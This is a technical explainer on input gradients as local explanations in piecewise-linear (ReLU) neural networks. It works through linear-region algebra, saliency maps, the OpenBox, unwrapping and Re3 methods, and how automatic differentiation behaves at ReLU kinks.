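# Input gradients as explanations of single predictions in piecewise-linear neural networks

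## What does it mean to explain one prediction by a gradient?

The input gradient of a prediction model is a list of numbers, one for each input variable. Each number is the rate at which the model's output changes when that variable changes slightly. Machine learning researchers use the input gradient to explain single predictions of neural networks, such as why a network gave one patient a high risk of heart disease or classified one photograph as a boat. This practice extends the way statisticians read regression models.

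A linear regression computes its prediction as a weighted sum,

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

where x₁ to xₚ are the covariates (the input variables, such as a patient's age or cholesterol level), β₁ to βₚ are their coefficients and β₀ is the intercept. Raise x₁ by one unit, hold the other covariates fixed, and the prediction changes by exactly β₁, whoever the patient is. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, puts the readability of such models down to this one-to-one match between parameters and covariates. A large positive coefficient marks a covariate that raises the prediction, and a coefficient near zero marks one that the model could do without.

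Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, adds one step. It forms the same kind of weighted sum, z, called the logit, and then maps it to a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A coefficient β₁ still gives the change in the logit per unit of its covariate, and this is the same for every patient. But the slope of the probability is β₁p(1 − p), which varies from patient to patient. With a coefficient of 0.8, that slope is 0.2 per unit for a patient at p = 0.5 and about 0.008 for a patient at p = 0.99. Anyone who explains a classifier by a gradient therefore has to choose which output to differentiate.

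All of this describes the model. A coefficient for age measures how the model's output changes with the number in the age column. It doesn't show whether ageing causes the disease.

### What could play the part of a coefficient in a neural network?

A neural network consists of layers. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe a layer in terms familiar from regression. It takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum (the "bias", or intercept in statistics) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. The outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The usual nonlinear function today is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a network that sorts inputs into many classes, the last layer produces one logit per class, and the softmax function,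 which generalises the sigmoid to many classes, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Each unit in a piecewise-linear network looks like a small regression, but its weights don't have the meaning of regression coefficients because the layers are stacked. For example, the heart-disease network that Wright and colleagues train has 22 inputs, a first layer of 64 ReLU units, a second of 32, and a single output. Age enters through 64 separate weights, and each of the 64 units then feeds all 32 units of the next layer. The network has 3,585 weights and biases, while a logistic regression on the same inputs would have 23. No single weight or bias in the network is "the effect of age", and the weights of later layers apply to intermediate quantities that don't appear in the patient's record. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its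 input features* makes the same point about a 22-layer image classifier.

Hechtlinger's way out is to leave the parameters alone and study how the output responds to the inputs. Take one patient, increase x₁ by a small amount h, hold everything else fixed, and divide the change in the output by h:

[f(x₁ + h, x₂, …, xₚ) − f(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ)] / h.

As h shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches the partial derivative of f with respect to x₁, written ∂f/∂x₁. The input gradient, ∇f(x), collects these partial derivatives for all the covariates. For a linear regression, ∂f/∂x₁ is β₁, so interpreting a regression by its coefficients is a special case of interpreting a model by its gradient. For a neural network, backpropagation (the chain-rule calculation also used in training) computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, however many covariates there are.

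The gradient at the chosen input x gives the slope of the plane tangent to the graph of f there. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, writes this as a first-order Taylor approximation, f(y) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x), whose error shrinks faster than the distance between x and y. The book also concludes that explanations of this kind are easy to understand because linear models are.

The extent to which a gradient's entries can be read like the coefficients of a linear model depends on how far from the input the tangent plane stays close to the function. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) notes that any model can take the form f(x) = θ(x)·x, with coefficients θ(x) that depend on the input. If θ is unconstrained, the result is no easier to interpret than any other deep network. Coefficients that change completely at the next data point explain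 very little, so θ(x) can be interpreted as a set of coefficients only if it is stable in some neighbourhood of the input.

### One prediction or the whole model

A regression coefficient describes both the model as a whole and its behaviour at each individual patient, because that behaviour is the same for every patient. A neural network can behave differently at different patients, so a description of its behaviour at one patient may not hold for the whole model. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation local if it concerns the prediction for an individual input and global if it concerns the network as a whole, with explanations of a group of similar inputs in between. An attribution, as the term is used here, is a local explanation that assigns a number to each covariate.

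The case for such numbers goes back to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010), which begins with a toy problem. A classifier must separate a triangle of points from its surroundings in two dimensions. Over all the data, both covariates are equally important. They are also equally important for individual points near the triangle's slanted side, but near each of the other two sides the classification depends almost entirely on one covariate. The overall ranking is therefore wrong for most of the points near those two sides, even though it is correct for the data as a whole.

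Baehrens and colleagues explain a single prediction with an "explanation vector", the gradient of a predicted class probability at that input. For two classes it is ∇p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the positive class. The sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in that covariate would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. For several classes, they differentiate the probability that the input does *not* belong to the predicted class, so a positive entry means that a small increase in that covariate would make the predicted class less likely.

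They tried the method on a drug discovery problem, using laboratory results for 6,512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. Each compound was a list of counts of 142 molecular substructures, rescaled by mean and variance. The classifier was a Gaussian process, a smooth probabilistic model rather than a neural network, trained on 2,000 compounds. On the other 4,512, nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic had mostly positive gradients, and all five known detoxifying ones had mostly negative gradients. The tenth toxic substructure appeared in few compounds.

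An average over compounds also agrees with textbook chemistry at that level, so this agreement alone doesn't show that local explanations are needed. The steroids are better evidence for them. A substructure called an epoxide generally makes a molecule mutagenic, and its gradient was positive in almost all the non-steroids that contained one. In almost all the steroids that contained one, the gradient was slightly negative. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect, so the local gradients recovered a real exception that is lost in the average over all compounds.

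Averaging can also work well. Hechtlinger trained a network with two hidden layers to judge whether film reviews were positive, using only which words occurred in them, and averaged its gradients over 25,000 test reviews. "Excellent" had an average gradient of 0.096 and "worst" had one of −0.160. A linear rule built from these averages agreed with the network on 24,907 of the reviews, and Hechtlinger concluded that the network had in effect learned a linear classifier. In such a case one set of coefficients can stand for all the local ones, but confirming this requires checking how much the local ones vary.

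### From class probabilities to saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image classifiers and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs to distinguish 1,000 classes. They too started from a linear model. If the score of class c for an image I were S(I) = w·I + b, with one weight per pixel, then the size of each weight would indicate how important its pixel is. A deep network's score is far from linear, so they approximated it near the given image I₀ by its first-order Taylor expansion, in which the gradient of the score at I₀ takes the place of w.

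The score is the logit of the class. Simonyan and colleagues prefer it to the softmax probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. They give this reason in the same paper, where they describe synthesising images that score highly for a class. Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated a probability, so the two founding papers explain different outputs.

A saliency map leaves out some of the information in the gradient. For a grey-scale image, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each partial derivative and arrange these values in the shape of the image. For a colour image, each pixel has three partial derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and they keep the largest magnitude. A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets the value 0.7, so the map doesn't show that the derivative was negative or that it belonged to the green channel.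 The maps in their paper are also averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

Saliency maps discard the sign of the gradient, which is a real drawback because the absolute value makes evidence for a class indistinguishable from evidence against it. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves them out of its comparison of methods for this reason. Without signs, a saliency map only ranks pixels and can't be read like a regression table, as a signed gradient can.

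The gradient has some value as a ranking of pixels. Simonyan and colleagues used the most salient pixels to start a colour-based segmentation, then drew a box around the resulting object. This gave an error of 46.4% on the 2013 ImageNet localisation task, although the network was not trained on boxes. Their fully supervised entry from the year before had an error of 50.0% on the same data, and the 2013 winner, which was trained on boxes, had an error of 29.9%. The gradient evidently tends to be large on or near the object. It is harder to judge how much of the result is due to the gradient and how much to the segmentation step, and finding the object is a different task from explaining why the network assigned its label.

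Other fields have long used the same quantity under other names. Economists and social scientists call it the partial effect (*Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, 2024). In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Montavon, Samek and Müller list its uses in medical diagnosis and ecological modelling under "sensitivity analysis". Hechtlinger wrote in 2016 that he could find no earlier work that used it for interpretation, which suggests that researchers in these fields rarely read one another's work.

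### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan's starting point, that the size of a weight in a linear model shows the importance of its pixel, sounds harmless. Ancona and colleagues give an example in which it fails, or at least in which "importance" turns out to have two meanings. Suppose a linear model predicts an investor's total capital in ten years from the amounts x₁ and x₂ that she puts into two investments:

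C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts. Her next dollar would therefore add more than nine times as much to the predicted capital if she put it into the second investment rather than the first. Now suppose she has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts a capital of $115,000, of which 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 comes from the first investment and 10 × 1,000 = $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which is an error because the two parts have to add up to the total.) In the same model, then, the second investment has the larger derivative, but the first contributes more to this prediction.

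The derivatives measure sensitivity, or how a small change in a covariate would change the output, while the two dollar amounts measure contribution, or how much of this output came from each covariate. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car detector, where the gradient addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than what makes it a car. Their sensitivity scores, the squared partial derivatives, sum to the squared length of the gradient, not to the value of the prediction.

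Contribution, unlike sensitivity, is measured relative to a baseline, or reference input. The $105,000 is what the first investment adds compared with investing nothing, so its baseline is zero. Zero is an obvious baseline for money but a strange one for a patient's age. In a linear model with an intercept, the products of each coefficient and its input value sum to the prediction minus the intercept. For a neural network, the corresponding product is called gradient times input.

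Different papers use "local" and "global" in opposite senses. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, use a linear model to explain the same terms and assign them the other way round. They call the coefficients global because they hold for every input, and the products of coefficient and value local because they belong to one input. Both usages are defensible, but a reader who doesn't notice the difference will mistake sensitivities for contributions and vice versa.

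Ancona and colleagues hold that people usually want an explanation to show contribution. That seems right for someone who asks why a loan application failed. But a chemist who wants to know which substructure of a promising compound to alter is asking about sensitivity, which is the use Baehrens and colleagues had in mind.

For a linear model, both answers start from the coefficients and differ only in whether to multiply them by the input values. A curved model raises a worse problem, because the gradient can be zero for a feature that decides the prediction. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from its neighbours and only horizontal position matters to the classification. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero and the explanation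 vector shows no influence for horizontal position. Second derivatives can recover the relevant direction, though not a sign, and they do not help where the probability is completely flat.

A ReLU network contains only weighted sums and on-off switches. Around almost every input, there is therefore a region in which no switch changes and the network is exactly a linear function plus an intercept. Inside that region, the tangent plane matches the network exactly instead of approximating it, and the input gradient consists of the coefficients of the linear function that the network applies to the input.

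## Why does a ReLU network's gradient equal a set of linear coefficients?

A network small enough to work out by hand shows where the coefficients come from. It has two covariates, one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

At the input x = (2, 1), the sum inside the first unit is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the sum inside the second is 2 − 1 = 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 2·2 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. For as long as both sums stay positive, ReLU has no effect, and the network reduces to

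f = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5.

This has the form of a linear regression with coefficients 1 and 3 and intercept −1.5. The network agrees with it at every point near (2, 1), so the two have the same partial derivatives there. Changing one input at a time confirms this. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 changes the two sums to 2.1 and 1.1 and raises the output by 0.1 to 3.6, so the slope is 1. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 changes the sums to 2.1 and 0.9 and raises the output by 0.3 to 3.8, so the slope is 3.

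The same weights give different coefficients near the input (1, 2). The second sum is −1 there, so ReLU turns it into zero and the network computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5.

### Multiplying out the layers

Larger networks need some bookkeeping. Collect the weights of a layer in a matrix W and its biases in a vector b, so that the layer's weighted sums are z = Wx + b. Applying ReLU to z has the same effect as multiplying z by a diagonal matrix D, with a one for each unit that is on (its sum is positive) and a zero for each unit that is off. A network with two hidden layers then reads

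h⁽¹⁾ = D₁(W₁x + b₁)

h⁽²⁾ = D₂(W₂h⁽¹⁾ + b₂)

f = W₃h⁽²⁾ + b₃

and substituting each line into the next gives

f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The product in front of x holds the local coefficients, one per covariate, and the bracket is the local intercept. Each further layer adds one weight matrix and one mask to the product. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) proves the formula for any number of layers. In the small network, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b₁ is (−1, 0), the output weights are (2, −1), and the output bias is 0.5. At (2, 1), both mask entries are 1, so the product is (2·1 − 1·1, 2·1 + 1·1) = (1, 3) and the intercept is 2·(−1) − 1·0 + 0.5 = −1.5.

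The coefficients in this expression depend on x through the masks, so they need not be the derivatives of f. In a ReLU network they are, because the masks depend only on the signs of the weighted sums. Each sum is a continuous function of the input, so a sum that is nonzero at x keeps its sign throughout some neighbourhood of x. If every sum is nonzero at x, the masks are therefore constant near x, where f is a fixed linear function plus a constant and its gradient is the product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Inputs where a sum is exactly zero need separate treatment.

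The product can also be written as a sum over paths. A path runs from one covariate through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. Each path whose units are all on contributes the product of its weights, and a covariate's coefficient is the sum of these contributions over all paths that start at it. In the small network, x₁ reaches the output through h₁ with a product of 1·2 = 2 and through h₂ with a product of 1·(−1) = −1, so its coefficient is 2 − 1 = 1. In a network with several layers, the coefficient for age can be a sum over thousands of paths.

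### Backpropagation computes the same product

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output backwards. It starts with the output weights W₃, which are the derivatives of f with respect to the units of the last hidden layer. It multiplies these by D₂, whose diagonal entries are the derivatives of ReLU at those units, 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. It then multiplies by W₂, D₁ and W₁. The result, W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, is the same product that gives the linear coefficients. In the small network, the output weights are (2, −1), the mask leaves them unchanged, and multiplying by W₁ gives (1, 3).

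We can choose only where to begin multiplying. The choice changes the number of multiplications but not the answer. If we begin at the output, each step multiplies a single row of numbers by a matrix. In the heart-disease network that Wright and colleagues trained, with 22 inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, this takes 32·64 + 64·22 = 3,456 multiplications, not counting the masks. Beginning at the input requires multiplying whole matrices together, which takes 45,760.

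A gradient call doesn't return the intercept, but one subtraction does:

local intercept = f(x) − (coefficients · x).

At (2, 1) the intercept is 3.5 − (1·2 + 3·1) = −1.5. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore give the complete local model of one output.

The intercept is the value that the local linear function would take at (0, 0), but (0, 0) lies in another region, where the network's output is 0.5. The intercept also differs from the output unit's bias, because the biases of all active units contribute to it. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) writes the local model as coefficients times inputs with no constant, which is correct only for a network without biases. In the small network, omitting the intercept would change the prediction from 3.5 to 5.

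### Why the regions are convex polytopes

The activation pattern of an input lists which hidden units are on and which are off, and an activation region consists of all inputs with the same pattern. In the small network both units are on at (2, 1), so the active region is the set of inputs with x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂. This is a wedge with its tip at (0.5, 0.5). The two lines that border it divide the plane into four regions:

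| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Coefficients | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (1, 3) | −1.5 |
| on | off | (2, 2) | −1.5 |
| off | on | (−1, 1) | 0.5 |
| off | off | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

With a single hidden layer, the boundaries are straight because each unit switches where a weighted sum of the covariates equals zero. Units in deeper layers take weighted sums of other units' outputs, which are not linear in the covariates. But once the on-off pattern of the earlier layers is fixed, those outputs are linear functions of x. The deeper unit's sum is therefore linear too, and its on-off condition is one more linear inequality. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) use this argument in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* to prove that each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. (Some authors reserve "polytope" for bounded shapes and would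 call the wedge above a polyhedron.) An algorithm in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) also works through the layers in order, starting from a cube of possible inputs and adding each layer's inequalities until the region is complete.

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex set. So if two patients have the same pattern, every hypothetical patient on the straight line between them has it too, and the same coefficients apply to all of them.

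A deeper unit's boundary can bend, but only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. It is flat inside each region of the earlier layers. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call this boundary a "bent hyperplane" in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. The regions are still convex because every bend lies on a border between regions.

Most conceivable on/off patterns never occur. Sudjianto and colleagues construct a network with two units in its first layer and four in its second. Where only the first of the two is on, the second layer receives a single varying number, and its four units switch on as that number passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Because they switch on in order, only five of their sixteen conceivable patterns are possible there. Where both first-layer units are off, the second layer receives only zeros, so no boundary runs through that part of the input space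 and all the coefficients are zero.

### Neighbouring regions with the same coefficients

Crossing a boundary changes the activation pattern but doesn't always change the coefficients. For example, if we add a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), to the small network and define f = 2h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + 0.5, then h₂ and h₃ both switch at the line x₁ = x₂. One turns off as the other turns on. Their combined contribution, −h₂ + h₃, equals x₂ − x₁ on both sides of the line, so the coefficients are (1, 3) on both sides.

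Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give the general condition for a kink to disappear in networks with one hidden layer. When several units switch along the same line (or hyperplane, with more covariates), each unit's sum is a multiple c of one common sum, and each unit has an output weight a. The kink along that line disappears if the products a·c add up to the same total for the units with positive c as for those with negative c. In the example, h₂ has a = −1 and c = 1, and h₃ has a = 1 and c = −1, so both totals are −1.

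Depth adds another way for activation regions to share coefficients. If a unit feeds only later units that are off, its switching can't affect the output. Hanin and Rolnick mention the extreme case, in which an entire layer is off and many activation regions merge into one. They also prove that, apart from special choices of the weights, the gradient differs between most activation regions.

Because of such cases, "linear region" has several meanings in the literature. Stargalla and colleagues collect six definitions and show that any two of them can give different counts for the same network. One of their examples has two hidden layers of three units each and computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)):

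| Definition | What counts as one region | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | the same, leaving out those that are only a line or a point | 5 |
| Convex region | one piece in the smallest possible division into convex pieces with one linear function each | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest connected open set with one linear function | 3 |
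| Closed connected region | a largest connected closed set with one linear function, again leaving out mere lines and points | 3 |
| Affine region | a largest set with one linear function, in one piece or several | 3 |

The count drops from seven to five because three neighboring activation regions share the linear function −x₂ and merge into one. Two of them lie below the axis x₂ = 0. One first-layer unit switches at x₁ = 0, the boundary between them, but the only unit it feeds is off, so the linear function stays the same. The third is the wedge above the axis where x₁ is greater than x₂. It joins the lower half of the plane along the axis, and the combined shape is not convex, so it counts as one connected region but needs two convex pieces.

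The first two definitions refer to the network's units, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. Hanin and Rolnick define linear regions as the connected pieces that remain after removing every point where the gradient jumps. These correspond to the open connected regions in the table. Others use "linear region" to mean an activation region. For example, *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) describes linear regions as polyhedra, but the dented region above is not a polyhedron.

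Two inputs with the same activation pattern always have the same coefficients, but inputs with different patterns can have the same coefficients too. When the patterns differ, someone using the gradient as an explanation has to compare the coefficients to find out whether the two predictions have the same explanation.

### Which components keep the equality

Few networks in use consist only of weight matrices and ReLUs, but the equality extends to any network built from parts that each compute a linear function plus a constant on each of finitely many flat-sided regions. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) explains why for two parts in sequence. Suppose the first computes Ax + b on one of its regions and the second computes Cy + d on one of its own. The inputs that lie in the first region and land in the second also form a flat-sided region, where the combination computes CAx + (Cb + d).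 The chain rule also gives CA, so the gradient still consists of the local coefficients.

A convolutional layer computes weighted sums of small patches of an image, using the same weights for every patch. This is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix with many zeros and repeated entries, which takes the place of a W in the product. The layer adds no linear regions of its own. Average pooling is also linear because it computes weighted sums with fixed weights.

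Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, so its mask contains that slope where ReLU's mask contains zeros. With a slope of 0.1 in the small network, the mask at (1, 2) has the entries 1 and 0.1, and the coefficients become (1.9, 2.1) instead of (2, 2). Chu and colleagues allow any activation function made of straight pieces, each with its own slope and constant. The slopes go into the masks and the constants into the local intercept. Hanin and Rolnick show that the activation regions remain convex in this general case.

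Maxout and max-pooling both output the largest of several candidate values. In maxout the candidates are weighted sums, and ReLU is the special case of two sums, one of which is always zero. In max-pooling they are the values in a small patch of the previous layer's outputs. As long as the same candidate stays the largest, either component copies it, and the corresponding row of the mask has a single 1 in that candidate's column. The pattern now has to record which candidate is largest, but the condition that one sum is larger than another is still a linear inequality, so the regions stay convex.

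A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, y = x + g(x). If g has the coefficient matrix A on some region, the whole block has the matrix A plus the identity.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each sum, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. When a trained network makes predictions, the mean and standard deviation are usually fixed numbers from training. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 4, a scale of 8 and a shift of 1, the layer computes 8(z − 2)/4 + 1 = 2z − 3, which is linear plus a constant. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, so they depend on the inputs. Dividing by a quantity that depends on the input is not linear, so the gradient no longer equals a set of linear coefficients. Anyone who wants to read the gradient as coefficients should first switch the network to prediction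 mode.

Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh have no straight pieces, so a network that uses them in its hidden layers has a tangent plane at each input, but the plane does not match the function over any region. If a ReLU network uses a sigmoid or softmax only at its output, the logits are still piecewise linear, and their gradients are the local coefficients.

### OpenBox

Several research groups have built methods that write out the local models. OpenBox, by Chu and colleagues, passes each training example through the network and records its activation pattern. For each new pattern, it computes a linear classifier, with coefficients and an intercept for every class, and the inequalities that define the polytope where that classifier applies. Chu and colleagues call the coefficients for a class its "decision features".

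One experiment compared OpenBox with LIME, which perturbs an input many times and fits a linear model to the network's responses. The networks classified small grey-scale images, distinguishing ankle boots from bags in one task and coats from pullovers in the other. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox reproduced the networks' predicted probabilities exactly. LIME's predictions differed from them, strongly for coats and pullovers, and sometimes fell outside the range from 0 to 1. For about half the images, OpenBox also gave the same coefficients as for the most similar other image, because the two lay in the same linear region.

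The exact match follows from the algebra, so it confirms only that the code is correct. A plain gradient call, with the intercept recovered by subtraction, would have matched equally well, because in a piecewise-linear network the gradient of a class score is the row of coefficients that OpenBox computes for that class. For these networks, Chu and colleagues are therefore too harsh in listing Simonyan's image gradients among the methods not guaranteed to reflect a network's exact behaviour.

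The gradient of the output shows how the prediction responds to each covariate but not why this particular linear model applies. OpenBox adds a description of the region where the model applies by also computing the coefficients of every hidden unit's weighted sum with respect to the covariates. These "polytope boundary features" show which changes to the input would switch a unit and so replace the linear model. OpenBox gets them by multiplying the matrices from the input side, which takes more computation than starting from the output side but yields the coefficients of every hidden layer along the way.

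Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same numbers to every class's coefficients would change all the decision features without changing any prediction. The decision features of a single class can therefore be misleading on their own. Subtracting the pullover row of coefficients from the coat row shows what separates the two classes in the network's classification, and the result equals the gradient of the difference between their logits.

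Exact coefficients can also be hard to read. For boots and bags, the coefficients for the region with the most images picked out recognisable parts, such as the ankle and heel of the boot, but for coats and pullovers they were cluttered. Training the network with constraints that favour few and non-negative weights gave much cleaner pictures and barely changed its accuracy on test images (86.7% against 86.8%). This meant changing the network itself, because the original network's local coefficients are fixed and an explainer cannot adjust them.

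### The unwrapping method

Sudjianto and colleagues wanted to examine credit-risk models the way statisticians examine regressions. Their "unwrapper", part of a Python package called Aletheia, collects the activation patterns of the training examples and computes a local model for each pattern. For a yes-or-no outcome, they treat the output layer as a logistic regression, so the coefficients apply to the logit.

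They also add ways to compare many local models. In a parallel coordinate plot, each covariate has a vertical axis and each region has a line joining its coefficients. If a covariate's coefficients are positive in every region, the prediction never falls as that covariate rises. If they change sign, the covariate has a curved effect or interacts with others. In the table of the small network's four regions, the coefficient of x₂ is 3, 2, 1 or 0, so raising x₂ never lowers the output. The coefficient of x₁ is 1, 2, −1 or 0, so raising x₁ can raise or lower the output, depending on where the input lies. A single gradient can't show either pattern because it gives the coefficients for only one region.

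They also define a "joint importance" for each covariate. To compute it, they multiply the covariate's squared coefficient in each region by the number of training examples there, add up the products, and divide by the total of these sums over all covariates and the intercept. If the small network had three training examples in its first region and one in its second, the sums would be 3·1² + 2² = 7 for x₁, 3·3² + 2² = 31 for x₂ and 4·1.5² = 9 for the intercept, which gives shares of 15%, 66% and 19%. Averaging each covariate's squared gradient over the training examples gives the same ranking without listing any regions. The measure depends on units, as a coefficient per gram is a thousandth of a coefficient per kilogram, so the covariates should be on a common scale.

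The list of regions is more useful for diagnosis because it shows how many training examples fall in each region and how well the local model performs on them. A gradient doesn't show how many training examples its region contains.

### ReLU Region Reasoning

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents a method called ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3). For one input, it determines the masks, multiplies out the network and returns the coefficients and the intercept, using the formulas above. It then calculates how much each covariate contributes to the logit and to the predicted probability, and traces which hidden units carry the contributions.

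Barua and colleagues compared the stability of Re3's explanations with that of LIME and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the covariates using a rule from game theory. They explained 15 test examples from each of five datasets 50 times with different random seeds. Re3 ranked the covariates identically every time. The average rank correlation between runs ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME and from 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP, and both did worst on a spam dataset with 57 covariates. These results are a good reason to be cautious about methods that rely on random sampling. But Re3 involves no randomness, so its perfect score was certain in advance, and a plain gradient call would achieve the same.

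They also describe the probability contributions as exact, but this overstates their accuracy, because the contributions use derivatives of the softmax function, which is curved. If we treat the small network's output as a logit, then at (2, 1) the logit is 3.5, the probability is 0.971, and the slope of the probability with respect to x₂ is 0.085. Raising x₂ by 0.5 stays inside the region and raises the logit by exactly 1.5, to 5, for a probability of 0.993. Extrapolating from the slope instead gives 0.971 + 0.043 = 1.014, an impossible probability. Computing the new logits from the local coefficients and then applying the softmax again gives the exact answer.

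Re3 also estimates how far an input can move before its local model stops applying, which a gradient alone doesn't provide. For each hidden unit, it divides the absolute value of the weighted sum by the length of the unit's weight vector, then takes the smallest result over all units. This gives the correct distance to the boundary for units in the first hidden layer. In later layers, the weights apply to the previous layer's outputs, so the formula measures distance in those outputs rather than in the covariates. For example, suppose a network has one covariate x, a first unit h = ReLU(10x) and a second unit ReLU(h − 5). At x = 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 for the first unit and 1 for the second, so Re3 reports a safe distance of 0.6. But the second unit switches off at x = 0.5, only 0.1 away. The correct divisor is the length of the gradient of the unit's weighted sum with respect to the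 covariates. OpenBox computes this gradient as its boundary features.

For images, Barua and colleagues treat the convolutional layers as fixed preprocessing and apply Re3 only to the layers after them. The resulting coefficients apply to 128 intermediate quantities that have no obvious meaning to a person viewing the image. If the convolutional layers contain only the kinds of components described above, this restriction is mathematically unnecessary, because a backward pass through the whole network gives the local coefficients of the pixels.

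## When does the gradient fail to match the coefficients?

The derivation above assumed an input strictly inside an activation region, piecewise-linear hidden units, a logit as the output and an unmodified backward pass. People often break one of these assumptions without noticing, because the software returns a vector either way. Some of the resulting errors are very rare, while others affect every prediction.

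### Inputs on a boundary

At the input (1, 1), the sum inside h₂ is x₁ − x₂ = 0, and the small network has a kink. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, but lowering x₁ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2, so the partial derivative with respect to x₁ doesn't exist. Backpropagation still has to use some value s for the slope of ReLU at zero, and the gradient it computes at (1, 1) is (2 − s, 2 + s). The widely used neural network libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch set s = 0, which gives (2, 2), the coefficients of the region where h₂ is off. Setting s = 1 would give (1, 3), the coefficients of the region where h₂ is on, and s = 0.5 would give (1.5, 2.5), which matches neither region.

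One unit at exactly zero usually does little harm, since the libraries then return the coefficients of a neighbouring region. Two units at zero can do more. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, give the example

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals x everywhere and so has the derivative 1 everywhere. At x = 0, both libraries return 0. The pattern with both units off occurs only at that one point, so the returned slope describes a region with no width. The three-unit version of the small network, f = 2h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + 0.5, has the same problem at (1, 1). Its coefficients are (1, 3) on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, but the computed gradient is (2, 2).

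The error can be any size. Kakade and Lee also write x as 10x − 9[ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)], and the libraries return a slope of 10 at zero. No single value of s works for every network. Setting s = 0.5 would correct both examples, but ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x, needs s² + s = 1, or s ≈ 0.618.

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, attribute the problem to automatic differentiation operating on programs rather than functions. ReLU(−t) + t equals ReLU(t) for every t, yet at zero TensorFlow returns a slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Two programmers who code the same model differently can therefore get different "coefficients" for the same patient. But Bolte and Pauwels prove that the computed gradient equals the true one almost everywhere, however the function is coded. The exceptions form a set with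 zero volume, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

But computers round, so a very small sum can come out as exactly zero. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, measured how often this changes the result of backpropagation. They drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a fully connected network and ran backpropagation on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, once with s = 0 and once with s = 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the libraries' default, the two results differed somewhere in the dataset for 40% of the draws.

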